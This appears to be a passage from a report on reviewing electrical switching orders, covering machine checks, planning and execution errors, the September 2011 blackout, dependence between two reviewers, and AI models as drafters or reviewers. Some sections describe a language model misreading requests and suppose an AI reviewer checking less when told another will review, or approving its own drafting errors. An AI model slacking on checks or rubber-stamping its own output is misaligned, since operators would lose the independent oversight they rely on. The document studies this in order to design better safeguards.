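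The layer could not ensure that the language model had understood the request. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary tasks, the model used the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records. In three other runs, the request was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The layer held each proposal for approval exactly as written. A test program approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have noticed that the second line was missing.

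### Errors in the network model

Rojas and colleagues warn that a pass is valid only for the model and data used in the check. This is the most serious objection to machine checks. The rule checker, the power-flow study and study mode usually share one network model with the program that wrote the draft, so they can all miss an error in that model. If such an error made one order in 500 unsafe, a utility with 3,488 orders a year would issue about seven unsafe orders a year, and adding more checks that used the same model would not reduce that number.

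A wrong switch position in the model can be as dangerous as missing equipment. Suppose Line 1 has a hand-operated link to a neighbouring line. The link is normally open, but a crew closed it during a storm and nobody updated the model. The draft order has no step to open the link, so Line 1 will stay live after both breakers open, yet the model-based checks find nothing wrong. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that modelling errors can cause false alarms or, worse, hide a problem that needs action. They add that companies often use one model to set operating limits and another to detect violations of them.

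As supporters of machine checks can point out, people who rely on the same records make the same mistakes, so the remedy has to come from other sources of information. The voltage test would reveal the closed link. A field operator who inspected the site before the switching could find it earlier, especially if the order required confirmation of every possible power source, including switches that the model shows as open. For fault (c), software could compare the network model with the utility's contracts with customers who own generators, which would reveal the factory's generator if the factory had registered it.

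### Missing and mistaken rules

A rule checker can enforce only the rules people have written. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) discusses this problem in European railway signalling. It proposes a system in which a language model suggests changes to the data and software tests them against formal rules. The catalogue contains 147 rules, but an error would still get through if no rule covered it or if a mistaken rule permitted it.

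A rule that is right in one situation can also be wrong in another. *Grid Edge Intelligence-Assisted Model Predictive Framework for Black Start of Distribution Systems* (2025) covers restarting a grid after a blackout, when separate parts may be running out of step with each other. Under its rules, an ordinary switch cannot close if both sides are live. Only special switches, which close only when the voltages match, can connect two live parts. But in one of Oracle's examples, moving load between two feeders starts with closing a switch that connects them while both are live. A checker with the blackout rule would reject this routine operation.

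Each utility would have to adapt the rules to its own equipment and have experienced switching staff review them. The effort has a lasting benefit because a new rule applies to every later order, whereas a dispatcher who learns from a near miss may never pass the lesson on to the next shift.

### False alarms

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound orders, and eight of a utility's 3,488 orders contain a real fault. Even if the checker finds all eight, it will raise 174 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 will be real. Dispatchers could soon start dismissing alarms, which is easy when the software lets them confirm every warning with one click.

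A utility can reduce the problem by blocking only the steps that are never acceptable, such as closing a breaker onto a recorded ground, and showing warnings for the rest. It could also require a second person's approval to override an alarm. At 30 minutes each, reviewing all 182 alarms would take 91 hours a year, compared with roughly 1,740 hours for a second review of every order. However, no second person would review an order that passed every check but isolated the wrong line or relied on a faulty model.

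### Software that changes without notice

A vendor's update to a language model may introduce new kinds of error into drafts that were previously reliable. The railway paper lists such drift as a risk. A gate outside the model limits the damage because its rules stay the same when the model changes. Mylonas and colleagues found that their rules held with four language models, although the share of tasks completed varied from 90% to 94%.

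An update to the checking software or a badly edited rule can remove a protection without anyone noticing. A utility could keep a set of faulty orders, including versions of faults (a), (b) and (d), and run them through the checker after every change. If the checker accepts an order it used to reject, the utility can restore the checker's previous version before the next crew starts work.

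## Which switching errors a reviewer of the written order can catch

Checking software and human approvers both examine an order before switching starts, so neither can stop a later mistake. Planning errors are in the order itself: a wrong device, a missing step or steps in the wrong sequence. Execution errors happen when people mishear a correct order, skip part of it or operate the wrong switch. A utility therefore gains less from a second approval as the share of execution errors rises.

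| What goes wrong | Example on Line 1 | Can a reader of the order see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The order never opens 113 | Yes, by comparing the order with the diagram |
| Wrong sequence | The order opens 103 before 101 | Yes |
| Wrong device in the order | The order lists 203 instead of 103 | Yes, by finding 203 on the diagram |
| Wrong records | The factory's generator is on no drawing | Only if the reader already knows about the generator |
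| Misheard instruction | The dispatcher reads out 103 and the field operator writes 203 | No |
| Skipped step | The field operator goes from step 2 to step 4 | No |
| Wrong switch operated | The order lists 103 and the field operator opens 203 | No |

In three of these cases, the field operator can end up opening 203, so an incident report that records only "wrong device operated" doesn't show whether a reviewer could have prevented the error.

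### What incident reports show

EPRI's first large collection of switching incidents appeared in 1996. According to Beare, the project began in 1993 with Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility. It used questionnaires and more than 400 incident reports from utilities to catalogue the causes of switching errors. EPRI's later reports build on that work and describe the mix of errors qualitatively.

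EPRI's *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005) reports that operating the wrong device is the most common switching error, which seems to favour the critics of document review. But in a 2004 analysis summarised in EPRI's *Critical Needs for Distribution System Operations* (2005), most of the deficiencies arose while control-room operators were gathering information and planning the work, and four cases involved operating the wrong device.

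The two findings are compatible. Planning can go wrong in many ways, such as an outdated drawing, a mistyped number or a forgotten step. Each may be rarer than operating the wrong switch, but together they can be more common. A single incident can also involve several deficiencies. According to the same EPRI report, miscommunication is another frequent cause of incidents, because control rooms and field crews mostly coordinate by phone and on paper. These findings indicate which errors are common, but not what percentage occur in planning or in execution.

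Incident data probably undercount planning errors. EPRI sorts incidents into three groups: switching that leaves the grid in an unintended state and causes harm, switching that does so without causing harm, and breaches of clearance or tagging rules that could have caused harm. If a field operator notices that 203 is on the wrong line and calls the dispatcher, the faulty order fits none of these groups. A notice for EPRI's research project, *Switching Safety and Reliability*, also warns that some errors may be undiscovered even when the error rate is low.

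### Slips and mistakes

EPRI explains the common errors with a model by the psychologist James Reason. People do practised work largely by habit, with occasional conscious checks. If a distraction displaces a check, a person may perform the right action on the wrong object (a slip) or omit the action (a lapse). In a rule-based mistake, the person is paying attention but applies a rule that does not fit, for example by treating a plain disconnect as one that can break load. EPRI's error-avoidance report attributes most errors in both planning and execution to slips and lapses, because these errors appear as omitted steps and incorrect device numbers.

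People usually notice their own slips within seconds, which is soon enough to correct a written order but may be too late when they are operating equipment in the switchyard. Rule-based mistakes are harder to notice because people tend to repeat the same reasoning when they recheck their own work. A second person usually finds these mistakes fairly quickly.

This is a good reason to have a second person read the order. EPRI recommends that at least one independent person review and sign every order, although that recommendation dates from when people wrote them.

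The model also explains why people operate the wrong switch so often. Switch labels differ by only one or two characters, and reading several of them can distort a field operator's memory of the number they are looking for. EPRI found that the right and wrong numbers often differed by a single digit. Reviewers can have similar trouble telling 203 from 103 on paper.

### The blackout of September 2011

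The September 2011 blackout began with an error in carrying out a written order. At 13:57 on 8 September, protective equipment bypassed a capacitor bank at Arizona Public Service's North Gila substation, near Yuma. The bank helped a 500-kilovolt line carry more power, and the utility sent a technician to isolate the bank. FERC and NERC (2012) found that the technician repeated each of steps 6 to 16 to the control-room operator and marked them all on his copy before starting any of them.

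He completed step 6 correctly but was also trying to find a maintenance crew to help hang grounds later in the job. He wrote the completion time on the line for step 8. After several minutes discussing the grounds, he looked at the order to find his place and resumed at step 9.

He had skipped steps 7 and 8. Step 8 was to close a switch that would carry the line's current around the capacitor bank, leaving almost none in the bank. Step 9 was to open a hand-operated disconnect. Without the bypass, the disconnect was carrying load, and it began to arc as he cranked it open. He couldn't reverse the gearing to close it, so he stayed beneath the arc and kept cranking, hoping to break the arc. At 15:27:39 the arcs from two phases touched, and the relays tripped the line within 43 milliseconds.

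Most of the line's power shifted to five 230-kilovolt lines that entered the San Diego area from the north. An automatic scheme would disconnect them if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, but nobody was monitoring that limit.

| Time | Event | Current on the five northern lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded transformers at Coachella Valley trip within a second of each other | 6,600 amps |
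| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips, and 444 MW of customer demand drops off within about 95 seconds | Up to 7,800 amps, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Transformers at the Gila substation trip | 7,400 amps |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers at Yucca and Pilot Knob trip | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | The line from El Centro to Pilot Knob trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
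| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects a line between San Diego's grid and the Imperial Valley's | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The automatic scheme cuts San Diego off from the north | Disconnected |
| 15:38:38 | San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area have all lost power | Disconnected |

The blackout affected about 1.4 million customers of San Diego Gas & Electric, 1.1 million in Baja California, 146,000 of the Imperial Irrigation District and 70,000 of Arizona Public Service. A customer here is usually one meter. Multiplying the customer count by two or three, a common way to estimate the number of people, would give between five and eight million. Full restoration took 12 hours in San Diego, 10 in Baja California and about six elsewhere.

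Step 8 was in the right place, so reviewers of the written order had no error to catch. An interlock or an observer in the yard might have stopped the technician. A control-room operator might also have done so by releasing the 11 steps one at a time instead of reading them all out in advance.

A reviewer might still have made the order more tolerant of mistakes by adding a step after step 8 to confirm that the bypass switch was closed. The technician resumed on the line after his misplaced time, so he would have reached that check first, but only by luck. If he had written the time one line lower, he would have skipped the check too.

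Reviewers could also have asked whether the grid would survive if the line tripped during the job. The line had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without causing a cascade. FERC and NERC considered its loss the start of the blackout but not the only cause, because operators should run the grid so that it can withstand the loss of any one line. But the affected utilities' studies did not predict what losing this line would do. The Imperial Irrigation District's studies showed no effect on the Coachella Valley transformers, which tripped within 40 seconds of the line's loss, so a reviewer who relied on those studies would have been wrongly reassured.

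### Errors that existing checks missed

The same inquiry describes a faulty written plan. In its plan for the day, the Imperial Irrigation District recognised that losing both Coachella Valley transformers would overload the one at Ramon. It planned to respond by starting gas turbines, but even the fastest needed about ten minutes, and the Ramon transformer tripped in less than four. A reviewer could have found this error by asking how long the turbines took to start.

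Reviewers could not have caught another error in the plan by reading it. The plan stated that protection would trip the Ramon transformer at 120% of its normal rating, as the utility had intended, but the actual setting was 207%. The plan matched the design, so only a check of the relay itself would have revealed the difference. In this case the wrong setting kept the transformer in service about four minutes longer.

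Chelan PUD (2021), a public utility in Washington State, reports a close call during switching on 9 June 2021, in which an "HLH" was on the wrong breaker. The abbreviation usually means a hot-line hold, which stops a breaker from reclosing automatically while a crew works on a live line. The staff had worked at the same substation and tie switch before, but this job involved a different breaker. The control house also had an unusual equipment layout, and the system operators were dealing with many uncommon problems at once.

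Chelan PUD lists oversight by system operations as a failed barrier because system operations missed the error during the switching. The causes the utility gives concern the site and the workload, not the wording of an order. The Imperial plan was a contingency plan, so neither case is a switching order that two reviewers wrongly approved. Together, though, the cases show that reviewers could approve a faulty order because they trust a wrong record or are too busy to notice an unusual arrangement.

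### How layout can hide an error

Some errors are in the order but hard to see. EPRI's *Study of Outage Request Switching and Clearance Forms* (2006) examined documents from 29 utilities, including 35 sets of switching instructions. Of those 35 sets, 27 suited both the control room and the field, and eight were for field use only. The 27 sets for both settings had the following features.

| Feature | Forms, out of 27 |
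|---|---|
| Space for the time of each step | 26 |
| Purpose of the switching | 21 |
| Space for a checker's initials | 20 |
| Type of each device, such as breaker or disconnect | 14 |
| Only one action in each step | 9 |
| Drawings or other material attached | 3 |
| The line or circuit to which each device belongs | 1 |

The last row matters most for fault (b). If the order reads only "open 203", the reviewer has to look up the number to discover that the device is on Line 2, whereas "open 203, Line 2 disconnect at Alder" makes the mistake visible on the page. EPRI also mentions incidents in which two devices with the same number were a major factor. When devices share a number, an order can give the correct number and still lead the field operator to the wrong switch.

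Putting several devices in one step was among the three most common defects. EPRI was concerned that a field operator could overlook one of the devices, especially if the step named three or more. According to EPRI's text, 16 of the 27 shared forms had this defect, but its table gives 16 as the number that gave each device its own step, which would leave 11 with the defect.

Listing several devices in one step makes a reviewer's work harder. If a step reads "open and tag 101, 111, 103 and 113", the reviewer can't tell whether the breakers will open before the disconnects. A missing device is also harder to notice in a list. With one device per line, the reviewer can mark each one on the diagram and see whether any connection to Line 1 remains closed.

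Twelve of the 27 shared forms printed instructions entirely in capitals, which makes words look more alike. Some used very small type, which can make similar words and numbers harder to tell apart. A few had no verbs and showed each action as an X under a heading such as "Open" or "Close". An X in the wrong column would reverse the instruction while leaving the device number correct.

The other two common defects were missing spaces for ticking off steps and for the names of the dispatcher and field operator. Only one of the eight field-only forms had a space for the time of each step, and three had a space for a tick or initials. These spaces mainly help the person doing the switching. They don't prevent every error, since the technician at North Gila had a place to write the time but wrote it on the wrong line.

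Of the 20 shared forms with space for a checker, 12 had room for only one checker. Three had up to eight spaces, but at the utility that provided eight, people usually filled in two or three and never all eight.

EPRI counted the features of sample forms but did not test whether better layouts reduce errors. One form with four of the defects came from a utility with a very low error rate, and EPRI considered layout a contributing factor but seldom the main cause of errors. The forms are two decades old. Still, adding the line's name beside each device takes little effort and helps a reviewer find one of the most dangerous planning errors.

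### If software writes the orders

Software that drafts switching orders would mainly change the number and type of planning errors, since people would still operate the switches. A rule-based program should make few of the slips that EPRI found in human planning. Its remaining errors would come mostly from bad records and missing rules, so a reviewer of the written order would have fewer errors to catch.

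A language model could add planning errors, but without a published error rate for drafted orders, nobody knows how many. A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. If execution errors stay constant, the new share of planning errors is

planning share = p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

where p is today's share and r is the factor by which the software multiplies planning errors. The values of p below are assumptions.

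| Planning errors today | If software halves them | If software triples them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 43% |
| 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 43% | 82% |

The share of errors made in planning limits what a second approver can achieve. If planning errors make up 40% of the total and the second approver catches three-quarters of those that would otherwise get through, the utility would prevent 30% of its errors. For a unit with 8.4 errors a year, that would raise the review time needed to prevent one error from 210 hours to about 690.

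If AI drafting software tripled the number of planning errors, a second approval would seem more useful because the reviewer would have more errors to catch, but switching would be more dangerous. A utility should therefore judge AI drafting by the total number of errors that reach the equipment, rather than the number reviewers catch.

AI drafting may also affect how often execution errors occur. EPRI notes that going over the order with the dispatcher and comparing it with a diagram help field operators remember the device numbers. Someone who used to write the order but now receives a finished draft may get less of that practice and be more likely to operate the wrong switch.

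Better layout could offset part of this loss. Software can easily print each device on its own line with its type, location and circuit. Those details should come directly from the network model, because a language model that wrongly chooses 203 might also label it "Line 1 disconnect", which would hide the contradiction from the reviewer.

Utilities can measure their own mix of errors by recording, for every incident and near miss, which device the order listed and which one the field operator moved. They would need to start before introducing drafting software to have a baseline for comparison.

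## Whether two reviewers fail independently

The estimate of what a second approver could prevent assumed that the approver catches three-quarters of the planning errors that would otherwise get through. The true share depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If they do, a utility can pay for a second review of every order and gain little from it.

### What a second reviewer is worth

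Suppose, for illustration, that 1 switching order in 100 is faulty and that each reviewer, working alone, misses 10% of faulty orders. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are faulty, and the first reviewer approves 10 of them. If the second reviewer is as likely to catch those 10 as any other faulty order, only 1 gets through.

This calculation is correct only if the reviewers fail independently. Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the other's more likely. Swain and Guttmann dealt with the same problem in a handbook on human error that they wrote for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They issued a draft in 1980 and the final version in 1983. If N is the second person's miss rate when working alone, their formulas all have the same form:

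second person's miss rate after the first has missed = d + (1 − d) × N

Here d is the degree of dependence between the two reviewers. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the second always misses what the first missed. Swain and Guttmann define three levels in between.

| Dependence | d | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate if N is 10% | Faulty orders that both approve, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
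| None | 0 | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 2.3 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Even with high dependence, the second reviewer cuts the number of faulty orders that get through by almost half. But the number that still get through is more than five times what a manager would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

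Dependence matters most when reviewers are careful. If each missed 1% of faulty orders, an independent pair would let through 1 faulty order in 10,000, while a pair with high dependence would let through about 50. If each missed half of the faulty orders, high dependence would increase the number let through by only 50%.

Dependence between reviewers also increases the review time needed to catch each fault. At the average workload in Beare's survey, 3,488 orders a year, the first reviewer would approve about 3.5 faulty ones. An independent second reviewer would catch 3.1 of these, and a highly dependent one would catch 1.6. A second review of every order takes roughly 1,740 hours a year, so each fault caught would take about 550 hours with an independent reviewer and 1,100 with a highly dependent one.

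### Where the formulas come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle levels of dependence by judgement. They first considered a logarithmic scale, but it gave pairs of errors such a low probability that analysts would have underestimated human error. They also tried 25%, 50% and 75%, but decided that this put low dependence too far from no dependence. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% because the results seemed believable for nuclear plants, and called these "interim values".

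Spacing the dependence levels at quarters, the rejected option, would raise the number of faulty orders let through per 10,000 from 1.5 to 3.3 at low dependence and from 2.3 to 5.5 at moderate dependence. The formulas are therefore useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second reviewer can shrink, but not for predicting a utility's error rate.

Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values of d in THERP, the handbook's method, have no documented technical basis. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise the levels for not covering the range of possible dependence consistently.

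Yang and Park have begun to estimate d from experiments. Student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant, and the researchers counted how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. In the eight examples they give, d ranges from 20% to 100%, always above the handbook's moderate level. However, each example rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed both actions. None of the examples is a pair of actions that no student failed together, which would have given a d of zero. The study also concerns successive actions by one person, and the failures of two people should usually overlap less.

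Swain and Guttmann's chapter also deals mainly with one person's tasks, although it includes cases in which one person checks another. They thought complete dependence between two people was unusual and complete independence even more so. They wanted analysts to use data instead of the formulas where data existed.

### Some faults are harder than others

Reviewers can miss the same faults without ever speaking to each other. An appendix to the handbook's draft, by the statistician R. G. Easterling, shows why. In his method, the analyst works out the chance of a double miss separately for each condition and then averages:

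chance that both miss = sum over conditions of (chance of the condition × chance that the first misses × chance that the second then misses)

Suppose that 5 of the 100 faulty orders have a fault that no reviewer can see, like (c), the generator missing from the network model. Each reviewer also misses 5 of the other 95, so each still misses 10% overall. Their misses among those 95 are independent, so both miss the same order in only 0.3 orders on average. Both also approve all five orders with the hidden fault, so 5.3 faulty orders get through. That is almost as many as under high dependence, even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

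The same reasoning applies to days when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of faults on ordinary days but 55% during storms, when a tenth of the orders come in. The average is again 10%. Two reviewers who work the same shifts would let through about 3.3 faulty orders per 10,000, because both are overloaded at the same time. Chelan PUD's near miss in 2021 happened while its system operators were dealing with many uncommon problems at once, and a second reviewer on that shift would probably have been busy too.

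### Experiments on pairs

No published experiment appears to have measured how often two dispatchers miss the same fault in a switching order. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory tasks, in which pairs sometimes did no better than one person and sometimes did almost as well as they would have if their errors were independent.

In an experiment for NASA that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 144 students flew a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map markers. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

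On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either number. If a lone student missed 31% of the unannounced events, two students who failed independently should both have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reports the crew study, in an aviation psychology journal.

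The experiment shows that a second person's presence doesn't guarantee a second check. But the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A reviewer who only had to read the order might do better. Dispatchers often have other work during a review, though, so the multiplication problems may be fairly realistic.

Psychologists call shirking in shared tasks social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people do three tasks from a simulated chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants were solely responsible for it, and others shared it with a partner. Together, two partners did not make significantly more cross-checks than one person working alone.

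In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people who did it alone. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave each person feedback on their own performance, which suggests it came from motivation rather than the difficulty of the task.

A loss of that size could cancel the benefit of a second approver. If a reviewer who normally catches 90% of faults caught a quarter fewer, they would catch 67.5%. Two such reviewers would both miss 10.6% of faults even if they failed independently, while one reviewer working at full effort would miss 10%. This assumes that the effect carries over from monitoring a process to reading an order.

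Reviewing a switching order is closer to the task in Cymek's (2024) *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, in which 60 people searched 320 images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and knew that neither inspector would see the other's results. Their computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

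The paired inspectors searched for about as long as those who worked alone. Lone inspectors found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%. If two people each found 39.8% independently, together they would find about 64% (Cymek gives 65%), so the pairs did slightly better than two independent inspectors would.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pairing, because the paired inspectors also scored higher individually. The first inspectors found 50% of the targets and the second found 46%. If they had failed independently, they would have found 73% between them. They actually found 71%, which implies a d of about 7%, between the handbook's low and moderate levels. This is a rough estimate from group averages, but a small overlap in what they missed is plausible because some targets were harder to see than others.

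Cymek then let the second inspector see the first inspector's marks, which were set by a script. The script marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for people working alone, though the difference from people working alone was not significant. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone did, and pairs still found 67%.

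The first inspectors searched longer than lone inspectors, which suggests that two-person review may also make people more careful because they know a colleague will see their work. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

Cymek also summarises an older experiment in which people checked a document for errors, a task even closer to reviewing an order. The second person spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked the document, but did not cut back when the earlier checker was less reliable. In another experiment, in which participants had several tasks at once, second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's results checked much less. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

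These results suggest that the benefit of a second person depends on how the two divide the work. Pairs gained little when they watched the same automated process together, but gained a lot when each person inspected everything, especially when neither saw the other's answers. Two-signature procedures such as Reclamation's fall between these cases, because the second supervisor sees the finished form.

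### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have more everyday experience with two-person checks than utilities do, and many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" checks, in which the nurses confirm the details together. In a primed check of a switching order, the reviewer would be asked, "203 is the Line 1 disconnect at Alder, right?" In an independent check, the reviewer would be asked, "Which disconnect isolates Line 1 at Alder?" and would answer without seeing the draft.

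Independent and non-independent double checks leave the same two signatures on the record, so the review warns that a completed form doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently or with full attention. It also finds that nurses often don't follow the double-checking procedure. The main obstacles include interruptions, high workload, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary.

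In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a drug safety simulation, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of them did so.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports the most discouraging result. Teams treating children in simulated emergencies made 29 drug ordering or preparation errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses' check included the wrong step, but neither nurse recognised it as wrong. In the other 15, the check did not cover the wrong step. Requiring nurses to complete the whole check might have helped with those 15, but would not have been enough for the first 14.

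Resuscitation allows seconds for a check, while a planned outage allows hours or days, so reviewers at utilities should catch at least some errors. The split between skipped and failed checks is more relevant to utilities. A reviewer can skip the line that lists 203, or read it and find nothing wrong, and the signature will look the same either way.

There is also evidence in favour of double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports missed doses in only 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions, which it equates to a 30% lower risk. However, wards that double-check may be more careful in other ways. The same paper cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most studies it covered did not define independent double-checking or measure whether staff did it, so we cannot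 tell from the review whether independent checks fail or hospitals rarely carry them out.

### How reviewers in a control room come to miss the same faults

**The reviewers use the same information.** Swain and Guttmann give the example of an accountant who receives a false but believable record of expenses and calculates the tax correctly from the wrong numbers. Two approvers of an order with fault (c) are in the same position.

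A shared draft can have a similar effect, because a false label on 203 would mislead both approvers before they looked at anything else.

Independence also depends on how the reviewers work. In the tax example, a person who adds up a column twice in the same direction is likely to repeat an error, and has a better chance of finding it by adding in the opposite direction. Waiting a day before redoing the sums makes the two attempts nearly independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day. A fresh look at a switching order may therefore catch a mistyped number but miss an error caused by a switching rule that both reviewers misunderstand.

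In Yang and Park's regression, d was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the plant's display. The results are preliminary and the model explained only about a third of the variation, but the finding fits the handbook's advice that tasks close together in space and time are more dependent. If so, two dispatchers who study an order together on one screen would be more likely to miss the same error than a dispatcher indoors and a field operator in the yard.

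**One reviewer outranks the other.** A junior dispatcher may wonder about 203 but assume that the senior dispatcher who has already signed had a reason for it. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) describe this kind of deference at a British nuclear operator, where people who checked a superior's work might not raise their concerns.

*Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis on airline safety, found that the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring in most of the serious events it examined from 2000 to 2020. We would expect this pattern if co-pilots hesitate to correct captains. But captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions, which would explain some of the pattern.

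Giving both reviewers the same rank would not make them independent. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, since such people are likely to think alike. Bonneville pairs a field operator with a dispatcher, which avoids some of this dependence, but only if the field operator feels free to argue with the dispatcher.

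**Each reviewer trusts the other.** Watson and Sides report that two-person checks at the same nuclear operator had become a superficial routine, and that staff believed somebody else would spot any errors. Watson and Sides are consultants who developed their own method for improving such checks, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses, but their description agrees with Sagan's warning about shirking and with the experiments on shared monitoring.

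In the document experiment, the second person checked less only when the first was highly reliable. A utility that puts its best dispatcher first may therefore get a weaker second review than one that puts a less experienced colleague first. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, second inspectors were also somewhat less likely to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, people know they are relying on their partner, and a supervisor could find out by asking them.

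Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one person's failure makes the other more likely to succeed. Swain and Guttmann give rivalry between colleagues as an example, but consider it rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate. A dispatcher who knows that a colleague makes mistakes may read that colleague's orders with extra care. A utility can't rely on this extra care, because it would probably fade as the colleague improved.

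### An AI model as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer would not defer to a senior dispatcher or get tired during a storm. It could review every order within seconds, as Lingxi does. Its value would depend more on whether it catches the faults that the human reviewer misses than on how many it catches in total.

Suppose the second person misses 10% of faults when working alone and has high dependence on the first, so that 5.5 faulty orders per 10,000 get through. If an AI reviewer that misses 20% of faults alone but has only low dependence replaces that person, 2.4 get through. The AI reviewer could miss about half of all faults when working alone and still do as well as the second person. These levels of dependence are assumptions, and the result would reverse if the same orders confused both the AI and the first reviewer.

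The more serious problem is dependence between the drafting model and the reviewing model. Lingxi both generates and reviews operation tickets. If the same model does both jobs with the same information and wrongly places 203 on Line 1 in a draft, it will probably approve that error in review. It could have an excellent record on faults that engineers plant and still miss most of the faults in its own drafts. A utility should therefore test an AI reviewer on the drafting software's real mistakes as well as on planted ones.

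Using a second vendor's model may help less than it seems. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that redundancy among AI agents requires diversity, because agreement between similar agents is weak evidence that they are right. Neural networks trained for the same image-recognition task can make overlapping errors even when their designs and training data are separate. Giving them different sensor data reduces the overlap more but does not eliminate it. By analogy, an AI reviewer that is given the customer contracts or recent photographs of the yard could add more than one that is given only the same network model.

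A human reviewer may also put in less effort with an AI partner. To study this, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Cymek's 2024 paper cites research of this kind as a sign that social loafing may extend to technological partners. If so, replacing one of two people with software would not make the other feel like the only check.

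AI reviewers might also check less thoroughly if they are told that someone else will review the order. The utility could easily test this by giving the model the same faulty drafts twice, once with that statement in its instructions and once without it, and comparing how many faults it misses.

Measuring the overlap between a person and an AI model takes more work. Both would review the same set of faulty orders separately, and the utility would calculate

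d = (share of the person's misses that the AI also misses − AI's overall miss rate) ÷ (1 − AI's overall miss rate)

Suppose the person and the AI review the same 200 faulty orders and each misses 20. If the AI misses 11 of the 20 that the person missed, its miss rate on those is 55%, and d is 50%, the handbook's high level. With a sample of only 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%, which puts d between about 24% and 74%. Even this test would take the person 100 hours, at 30 minutes per review.

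Comparing two AI models on thousands of faulty orders would cost little. It would show whether the second model catches errors that the first misses, but not whether either model catches errors that a dispatcher misses.

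## Whether reviewers keep checking a system that is usually right

A dispatcher in a test with planted faults knows that some of the orders are wrong. In daily work, the same dispatcher might approve hundreds of sound drafts in a row and come to expect the next one to be sound too. Psychologists have studied for decades how people check automation that seldom fails, mostly using simulated flights and process plants. No published experiment appears to have tested dispatchers reviewing AI-drafted switching orders, so applying these results to a control room takes some judgement.

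### Three ways to miss a fault

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. A dispatcher with a phone ringing and three outage requests waiting may see a draft from software that has been right all month as the safest place to save time. If the draft is sound, the shortcut does no harm and the dispatcher is more likely to take it again. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They found that a failure people notice has a stronger effect than good experience, but reliable software seldom produces such failures.

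Automation bias, or relying too much on the software's output, can affect even a reviewer who has checked the order. The dispatcher looks up 203, sees it on Line 2, and assumes the software had a reason for choosing it.

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Someone who searches hundreds of images for an object that rarely appears tends to give up sooner and to report more readily that it is absent. This may partly explain why people working alone in Cymek's inspection experiment missed more than half of the targets. A dispatcher would face the same problem when reviewing a very careful colleague's orders. A fair comparison between AI and human drafts therefore needs the same share of faults in both.

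| Effect | What the reviewer does with an order that lists 203 | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Does not look 203 up | A good record and other work to do |
| Automation bias | Finds 203 on Line 2 but trusts the draft | A specific recommendation from the software |
| Rare-target misses | Looks for errors but passes over 203 | Few faults, whoever wrote the order |

### Constant and varying reliability

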